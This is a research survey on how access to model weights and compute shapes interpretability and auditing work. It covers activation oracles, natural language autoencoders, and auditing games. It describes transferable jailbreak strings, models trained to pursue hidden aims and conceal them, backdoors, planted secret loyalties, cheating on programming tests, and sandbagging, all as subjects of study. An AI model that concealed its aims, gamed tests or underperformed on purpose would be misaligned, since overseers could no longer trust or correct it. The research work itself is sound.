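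Jailbreak research gives some evidence of how well findings from open models transfer to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of open models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of attempts succeeded on Claude 2. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna was a good stand-in for GPT-3.5 because the two were related, and Claude 2 would have needed a different stand-in. Outsiders rarely know enough about a closed model's training to choose a stand-in this way.

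### Three threats to inference

Michaelov and colleagues ask what a scientist can validly conclude from experiments on a closed model, and name three problems.

One problem with studying a model through an API is that the model may change. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test contained only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. Whether the models' abilities had changed or only their usual answers, a paper about the March versions would have misled readers in June. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who used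 images to run their evaluations again.

Michaelov and colleagues would accept a closed model as stable if the provider let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable time and gave trustworthy assurances of both. They knew of no provider that met these conditions. Anthropic's fixed snapshots partly meet the first. Anthropic withdraws old models from use because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, but researchers can't run experiments on weights in storage.

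Outsiders also don't know which part of the system produced an answer. A chat product may include a hidden system prompt, web search, filters and more than one language model. Even the rule for picking each token from the probabilities affects the text, and providers seldom disclose it. In an experiment on Claude Fable 5.1's refusals, for example, either the model or a safety classifier may have declined a request. Anthropic's API labels the classifiers' refusals, but a customer can also have requests the classifiers decline passed to another Claude model, and a careless researcher might then attribute that model's answer to Fable.

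The last problem is that an API may not provide probabilities. A researcher may then have to ask the model which of two sentences is grammatical, instead of measuring which one it is more likely to write. Michaelov and colleagues warn that this is a different task. It tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar, which tends to favour larger models with more fine-tuning, and so may make closed models look better than they are.

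How much these problems matter depends on the aim of the research:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | In principle, if the version is stable | Yes |
| Compare models | In principle, if outsiders also know what surrounds each model | Yes |
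| Explain behaviour from outputs | In principle, if the provider also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

By this standard, Petri's finding about harmless wrongdoing shows that some models can behave this way. Showing that one company's model does so less often than another's would require stable versions and knowledge of the surrounding systems. Turpin and colleagues' experiment with hints showed that a model's explanation can omit what changed its answer, and later updates don't invalidate that result. But the 36% figure applies only to the systems they tested.

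### The case for studying closed products

Product components such as the system prompt and the memory of past conversations make it harder to study the language model itself, but research on how AI affects people has to include them because hundreds of millions of people use the whole product. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this kind of research and for research on possible harms, where a single confirmed case can matter whatever caused it. An experiment on an open model alone could miss a harm that comes from these components.

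Black-box experiments are also cheap to repeat. At the prices in OpenAI's changelog, sending 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and receiving 1,000 tokens in reply to each, including hidden reasoning, costs about $110 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $6 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. On Claude Fable 5.1 it costs $550. The researcher needs no graphics cards and can measure how a closed model changes by running the same prompts again when a new version appears. Michaelov and colleagues argue that even if the work is cheap, it is unclear what anyone learns from it if the conclusions are unreliable.

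However, some conclusions can be reliable without any knowledge of a model's internals. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) concentrates on black-box methods because they apply to every kind of generative model and because internal information is hard to use. One of these methods sets a threshold for withholding answers. Suppose a hospital wants to withhold a closed model's riskiest answers, but no more than 5% of all answers. It collects 999 typical prompts, scores the model's answers for risk, and uses the 950th-lowest score as the threshold.

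If the next prompt comes from the same population and no two scores are equal, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The top 50 places lie above the threshold, so the hospital has a 5% chance of withholding the answer. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, but the model must stay the same, so the hospital would have to collect new scores after every update, including any that the provider didn't announce.

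## Do access and cost decide what is invented, or only what is scaled up?

Access and cost plainly affect who can study which model. They may also affect which methods researchers think of in the first place, which is harder to establish. A method passes through four stages before it becomes a standard tool, and the two limits could matter at any of them:

1. Someone has the idea.
2. Someone shows that it works on a small model.
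3. Someone applies it to a frontier model.
4. Many other researchers take it up.

Two groups reached the second stage with SAEs in parallel in 2023, using small models. Only the third stage, on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, required a company's weights. This suggests that limits on access and cost matter late in a method's development. But one method is weak evidence, and there is a well-known argument that tools matter much earlier.

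### The hardware lottery

The argument comes from *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the ingredients of today's deep networks, including backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, but their chips were poorly suited to running them. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one after another and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, whereas a neural network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics chips, developed for games and animation, could do this, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network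 that classified cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers programmed in LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helps explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

In these examples, the idea came first and inadequate tools delayed the later stages. However, a field can lose an idea if the delay is long enough. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he struggled to make sufficiently precise components. A century later, others had to rediscover several of his principles.

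Hooker also asks whether researchers avoid ideas that would run badly on the chips they have. This would affect what is invented, but it is much harder to show because the evidence would be ideas that nobody pursued. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines can run. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers can influence the lottery by directing hardware design or by writing software for chips that are not yet widely available. The sparse kernels that OpenAI wrote for its SAEs are a modest example from interpretability.

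Interpretability researchers depend on another tool, the model they study. Anyone with enough money can rent graphics chips, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude's weights. If tools determine which ideas people have, the methods best suited to a frontier model would come only from companies that own one.

### From activation oracles to natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a good test of this prediction. They turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and Anthropic developed them to audit its own models.

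Their forerunner, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers give it an activation and a question, such as what language the text is in. Training requires questions with known answers, so they use activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction supplies the answer. In one training example, a user tells a chatbot to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The oracle receives only an activation from the conversation and must predict how the chatbot will engage the user.

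In *Activation Oracles*, Marks, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on several kinds of question and found that more data and more varied data improved them. They tested one on a model that had learned to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle could recover the word from the model's activations, even though it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

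Activation oracles can only learn from cases where researchers already know what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training a natural language autoencoder to rebuild activations, as an SAE does, but from text rather than from a few directions.

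It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces a vector R(z). Training tries to make this loss small:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

An explanation therefore counts as good if someone who sees only the text can work out the original numbers. Training goes as follows:

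1. **Warm start.** An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never met a middle-layer activation where a word should be. The team cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a model might be attending to there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4.
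2. **Training the verbalizer.** Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a word, so the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and receives a score. For its open-model versions, it used an algorithm called GRPO. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four explanations give errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely.
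3. **Training the reconstructor.** At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary gradient descent, with the true activation as the target.

Explained variance eventually reached 0.6 to 0.8. The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's earlier behavior prevented this. To check whether the explanations contained hidden codes, the team paraphrased them or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

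The explanations still contain many false details. For a passage on Korean royal records, a verbalizer's explanation might include a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specific details, especially themes that appear at several neighbouring tokens.

The team also used the method to steer the model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit references in the explanation to mouse ones, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. The explanation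 had evidently captured something that influenced the rhyme.

### What a verbalizer costs

Many university groups could afford to train one. For the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,150 at the rental price assumed earlier. The warm start and any failed runs would add to this cost.

Using the verbalizer is the expensive part, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, one explanation would take:

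2 × 9.24 × 10^9 × 500 ≈ 9.2 × 10^12 FLOP

The encoder of an SAE with 131,072 directions needs about a ten-thousandth of this compute for the same activation, and a linear probe needs about 7,000 FLOP. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

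### Which stages needed Claude?

Researchers could come up with the idea without access to Claude's weights. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a researcher named Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method.

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Chalnev trained small add-ons to the model instead of two full copies, and limited descriptions to 128 tokens. Training began with a warm start on about 50,000 examples, followed by 4,000 steps of GRPO. If each step covered 32 activations with four descriptions each, the whole run generated at most about 65 million tokens, only about twice as many as the resampling method described earlier needs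 for a single chain of thought.

Chalnev turned 1,000 activations into descriptions and each description back into a vector, and the nearest match was the right activation 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often kept the structure of a scene and changed its contents. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Linear probes did better on all six classification tasks. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the right answer in 50 attempts, although a probe read the answer's first digit from the same activations every time.

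Chalnev concluded that the text is mostly a guess at the words around an activation. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer an answer that wasn't in the activation. Anthropic's version shares this second problem.

The idea therefore passed the second stage on an open model, but not convincingly. Anthropic used longer explanations and a different warm start, and it trained larger models, but no experiment shows which of these differences mattered most. Many researchers might have dropped the method if they had seen only the Qwen results. Hooker's warning that poor tools can make a good idea look like a failure applies here more than anywhere else in this story.

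Using open models doesn't necessarily lead to poor tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some of their early experiments on Gemma 3 27B, and added one part of the training recipe after finding unusually long vectors in that model. Of the three Claude models they studied, the largest, Opus 4.6, gave the best results on four of five tests of the explanations. But the three runs had different training budgets, so this doesn't show that the method needs a frontier model.

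The third stage did require Claude's weights. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and nobody outside the company could have done that.

The design probably also limits what Anthropic can publish. A verbalizer for Claude begins as a complete copy of Claude, and training changes it only partly. Anyone who downloaded it would have most of what the company protects by keeping the weights private, and a little further training might restore much of the original model's behaviour. Releasing the reconstructor would reveal Claude's earlier layers. An SAE carries much less risk because it contains none of the model's own weights, but OpenAI still released only an online viewer for its GPT-4 SAE. Anthropic released its training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, but none for Claude. A company could instead build the verbalizer from an unrelated open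 model, though that model would have to learn to read another model's activations from scratch.

Two working versions of an idea from 2023 appeared at about the same time, some three years later, probably because the tools they needed had become available. DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024, and Chalnev took the verbalizer's design directly from activation oracles. This fits the hardware lottery quite well, except that the missing tools were public algorithms and recipes rather than access to a closed model.

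### Language models that read weights

In another recent line of work, a language model reads a network's weights without any activations. Some of these experiments reverse the usual roles by using a closed frontier model to study a network small enough for anyone to train.

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could interpret and edit a network's weights directly. Given a prompt containing the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network, Astra answered with 99% confidence that the network had learned to play Breakout. Astra also edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

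Critics replied the next day. Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the two results came from different techniques. Astra had read raw weights only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. It repaired Qwen by writing Python programs, and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer would. Goedecke (2026) noted in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the prompts for the game networks labelled the inputs, for example as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heat map, from which a person could recognise most of the games.

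Other researchers ran new experiments within days. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle pictures, but it gave CIFAR-10 as the answer for three networks trained on photographs of fast food too. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude still found the outputs that belonged together, but it named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, so all the names were wrong. Ahmed concluded that Claude combines correct local arithmetic with guesses based on famous datasets.

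Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted a known pattern in networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients. In one, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Astra then had to describe what each network computed, under different conditions:

| Astra's access | Size of network | Planted patterns found |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 353 weights | 12 of 12 |
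| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 |
| Calculator holding the weights | 353 to 38,401 weights | 27 of 27 |
| Calculator that only returns predictions | 3,457 and 38,401 weights | 12 of 12 |

Once Astra could run calculations, seeing the weights made no measurable difference. It could test the network on as many made-up patients as it liked and watch the predicted risk. This works for a smooth function of 20 numbers. A language model accepts far more possible inputs, and an investigator could easily miss the one that matters, so the result is weak evidence on whether investigators can study frontier models without white-box access.

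Astra struggled with 3,457 weights and Takehi and colleagues had success with 17,253, but their tasks were different. Recognising a familiar game from labelled inputs takes much less calculation than measuring how two variables combine.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, had already shown in October that the model used to interpret another model's weights doesn't have to be closed. The University of Oxford researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, an open-weight model they chose partly because it could be trained on one GPU. They gave it the weight matrices of small transformers, with each row treated as a word. These transformers had only about 2,000 weights each.

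They first tried to make Qwen simulate part of a target in a single step. Accuracy stalled at 45%, which Qwen could reach by using the input and ignoring most of the weights. When they split the calculation into five steps and left the simpler operations to ordinary code, accuracy rose to 99% on targets Qwen had not seen.

They then trained a second version to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its training examples contained only harmless defects, such as dead neurons, but it still separated backdoored from clean networks with an AUROC of 0.93 for a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds. The best simple statistical test did slightly better than the oracle on the standard kind (0.93 against 0.89 in that comparison). When the attacker used a much weaker signal, the test fell to 0.45, worse than guessing, while the oracle scored 0.77. The oracle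 also raised many false alarms, flagging a fifth of the clean networks at a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors.

Neither approach is close to working on a real language model's full weights. Kabra and colleagues expect theirs to need too much compute beyond a few million weights. Pasting the weights into a prompt would take more than 2 billion tokens even for Qwen3.5-0.8B, at three tokens per weight.

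These experiments show how quickly outsiders can test an idea when access is cheap. Liu and Yang, who work in Tianjin and had no dedicated funding, started their first run on 4 November, two days after the original report. Ahmed, at BRAC University in Dhaka, began the same day. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing the complete logs of every experiment, which also made checking easier. Outsiders can also test natural language autoencoders on open models, but they can't repeat the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

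### Limits that prompt inventions

Most of the methods discussed so far have a similar history:

| Method | Small models that were enough to develop it | Use that needed a developer's access |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | GPT-2 | None essential |
| Sparse autoencoders | Pythia and a one-layer transformer | Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 |
| Natural language autoencoders | Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B | Audit of Claude Opus 4.6 |
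| Reading weights with a language model | Networks of a few hundred to 172,000 weights | None so far |

On this evidence, closed weights mostly affect the third stage, while limited compute has also led researchers to invent methods. Researchers developed attribution patching because exact patching takes so much compute, and Google developed its rolling probes to check very long prompts with little compute. Lack of access can also lead to new methods, as with the lie detector built from yes-or-no questions. Someone with unlimited compute and every model's weights would have had little reason to develop any of these.

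So the limits do influence invention, though perhaps less by preventing ideas than by deciding which problems seem urgent.

### Other explanations

How well a method works may also decide whether it is scaled up. DeepMind moved away from basic SAE research despite having full access, and its own poor results are enough to explain the decision. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the oracles that their developers had released for Qwen3. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and the oracles gave made-up details when asked for specifics. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation. A method with these problems may spread slowly even if it is easy to obtain.

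Researchers also carry ideas from one project to the next. Subhash Kantamneni, Euan Ong and Samuel Marks worked on both activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. Kantamneni had also co-written the 2025 comparison in which SAEs showed little advantage over ordinary probes. Someone with that experience might naturally look for a different way to read activations, whichever models were available.

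Training programmes shape what newcomers work on. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post, reports tests of the oracles done in the MATS programme under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind. The Anthropic Fellows Program contributed to the work on natural language autoencoders. But the effect of such programmes is hard to separate from the effect of access, because they can also provide compute and sometimes contact with people who have a frontier model's weights. If Fraser-Taliente had been a student elsewhere, the idea for natural language autoencoders might have become another small experiment on Qwen.

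Shared software matters mainly at the fourth stage. A student who can install a library and train an SAE in an afternoon has less reason to try a method that needs months of programming. This is Hooker's software lottery on a small scale, and the main obstacle is programming time rather than money. Commercial use favours a different set of methods. Any company that runs a chatbot has an obvious use for probes that screen conversations at almost no cost, whereas a verbalizer that writes 500 tokens per activation is useful only to the few people who audit models.

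Counting the models studied in interpretability papers, by year and by the authors' employers, would help to weigh these explanations. If access matters most, researchers outside companies should change methods soon after a stronger open model appears, and some kinds of method should come only from companies, even in work on small models. If merit matters most, researchers inside and outside companies should drop a method at about the same time, after the same bad results. If people and training matter most, researchers should take their methods with them when they change employers.

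The count would have to record a method's first demonstration separately from its first use on a frontier model. Otherwise, Anthropic and OpenAI would seem to have invented methods that they were only the first to scale up. The count would still miss ideas that researchers gave up before writing a paper because they could not use the model they needed.

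## Does deeper access find what shallower access misses?

Outsiders can develop most interpretability methods on open models, but only the developer of a closed model can use them on it. How much this matters depends on whether the methods find problems that a patient investigator would miss with prompts alone. Researchers have tested this mainly with auditing games, experiments in which one group trains a hidden property into a model and another group looks for it. So far, training data and the ability to fine-tune have helped auditors more clearly than activations have.

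### What an audit is for

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. The auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the auditor could search for harmful prompts using gradients, look for the fault in the activations, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data and documentation, and to state in their reports what access they had.

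Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejected all five of the paper's objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). Her audits use records of how a system treated real people, so they don't need invented test inputs. She thinks an audit should establish whether a system harms some group, such as Black patients, and leave finding the cause to the engineers who will fix it. In her view, an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. She does not care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

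The two sides have different systems in mind. A hospital algorithm that ranks patients has a narrow task, a long record of past decisions and a known kind of harm to look for. A new language model has no such record before its release, and people will use it in ways that no test covered. O'Neil's argument also depends on the word "consistently", because a model that can recognise tests might pass all of them and then behave differently in use.

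Looking inside the model may help even in a search for discrimination. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) often found substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests found little. It then confirmed the bias with a different input-output test, so an outsider could have found it by choosing the right inputs.

### Weights or training data?

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known auditing game, which took place at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described a fictitious Oxford study that found 52 specific errors in reward models, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors.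 It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models instead of a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model:

| Team | Access | Route to the hidden aim | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An SAE direction | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prompting and SAEs | 31 |
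| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Prompting, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 3 only prompted the model, as Team 4 did, and never used the weights, so the result supports white-box access less than it seems to. Team 3 supplied the opening words of the model's replies, a technique called prefilling, and read hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and searching the training data for those words would have turned up the invented documents. The team actually found them slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name, which the model that wrote the documents had used too often.

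Team 4 could in principle have found the same clues, and it came close: the model's ratings of its own tendency to flatter averaged 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behavior directly, and it identified fewer than 15% of these behaviors. Its members also came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size and experience, so the comparison suggests at most that training data matters a lot.

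Team 1's success looks like better evidence for white-box methods. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and inspected the SAE directions most active on it. After 90 minutes and almost 200 directions, the researcher found one that responded to the invented documents.

Marks and colleagues later gave the same sentence to a small open-source embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. The 20th-closest document in the training data was one of the invented ones. This search did not use the audited model, so the SAE may only have matched one text about odd AI behaviour with another, without revealing anything hidden in the model.

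SAEs did better in further tests. When the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation containing a chocolate recipe, embedding search usually failed, but a relevant SAE direction was sometimes still among the most active. The researchers also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. Of the SAE's million directions, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those concerned reward-model errors. An auditor could easily read 83 descriptions. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and an auditor might not have thought to examine that marker.

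The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the data. The invented documents made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences the teams received (0.01%), but they described the model's motive outright. Real training data would probably contain nothing so explicit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B and tried two black-box methods that had worked on the original. Having the model write the user's next message had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and having it continue an ordinary text about an assistant with strange habits had done so in 11.4%. The two methods almost never worked on the replica once it had learned to conceal its aim.

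An SAE trained on the unmodified Llama did better. One of its directions was active wherever the replica exploited an error, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. But in the original Llama, the same direction responded mainly to chemistry and other technical content. An auditor could therefore have overlooked it, though the researchers did not run a game to test this.

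### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, could replace the training data. They used the Claude 3.5 Haiku target again, but this time the auditor was a language model agent that planned its own investigation and used tools. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs without any training data. Agents without the autoencoder found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text had directions for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the aim that connected them.

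In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations across the reply, and found explanations that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The reply did not mention this bias, and the agent had no documents to search. This game gives the clearest evidence of all the auditing games that reading activations can reveal what prompting misses, although at least 85% of the runs failed.

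The explanations may not have come entirely from the activations. The part of the autoencoder that writes them started as a copy of the target, so it had also been trained on the invented documents and may have drawn on them. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models, and someone auditing a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The grading may also be a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the rules of an earlier experiment to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They settled on the new rules before grading all the runs.

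The autoencoder gave no advantage to agents that could search the data containing the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents that also received the data from later stages of training did worse, because they expected the fault to lie there and spent most of their time on it. For them, the autoencoder helped again.

### Fifty-six targets and thirteen sets of tools

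Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Four models share each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it and two from documents that describe it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly against admitting it.

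The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 audits for each combination of target and condition, the total was 11,648, far more than human teams could carry out.

| Extra tool | What it needs from the target | Success rate |
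|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts at once | Continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many prompts at once | Writing the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts at once | Continuing a reply that the agent began | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Changing activations | 22.3% |

When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March, they reported about 37% for plain chat and above 50% for the best tools. The figures in the table come from a later version of the paper.

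For the three best tools, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent received all the answers. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with plain chat. The improvement therefore came from asking many different questions, which takes little compute and no access to the model's internals.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents with weaker concealment training. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same weaker concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with stronger concealment training, agents with white-box tools did three to four percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. Activation oracles, which answer questions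 about activations, were among the best white-box tools, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

Some cases were very different from these averages. One model argues against regulating AI when users discuss particular laws. In the version that learned this from documents and had weaker concealment, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. (The March announcement gave 88% for the oracles and 0% for chat.) But text completion and prefilling with many prompts each worked in 15 runs, so even here the agent didn't need activations.

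No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. User sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it used many prompts. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

These results do not show that an ordinary customer could audit a model as well as its developer. The three best tools count as black-box because they return only text, but many providers do not offer them. Anthropic's Fable models reject prefilled replies, as described earlier, and chat APIs generally don't let customers send raw text without the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An outsider with an ordinary API would be closer to the 35.5%. A company could still offer auditors all three tools without sharing weights or activations.

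The best tool's advantage also came from the models that had learned from documents. Text completion with many prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models when concealment was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. It must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models that had learned from conversations, since its overall average was 58.0%. A model trained on documents is likely to reproduce something like them when it continues raw text, which would explain the difference. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these targets a dangerous real model would resemble most. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box methods missed a planted loyalty at three of four levels of prior knowledge.

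### Why good evidence doesn't always lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They applied each tool to fixed prompts and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's audits, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often ignored a tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

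A tool could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent time investigating these. Agents with Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from the reports that were unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

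The judge in the simpler test also had an easier job, because it knew the answer and only had to recognise evidence for it, while the agents had to think of the answer themselves. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the results needed to pass the tests. The SAE revealed directions for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. They made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. When Petri's reports described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agents mistook this for flattery.

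AuditBench therefore measures how well one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses each tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have surpassed. A stronger agent might get more out of a long, noisy list of SAE directions, but it might also ask better questions in plain chat, so white-box tools would not necessarily gain the most. The SAE and activation-oracle tools had gone through several rounds of filtering because their raw output was too long for the agent to use.

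### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Companies decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities. A model could avoid those safeguards by deliberately doing badly on the tests, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. A team of three or four people was given five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and had to tell which were sandbagging.

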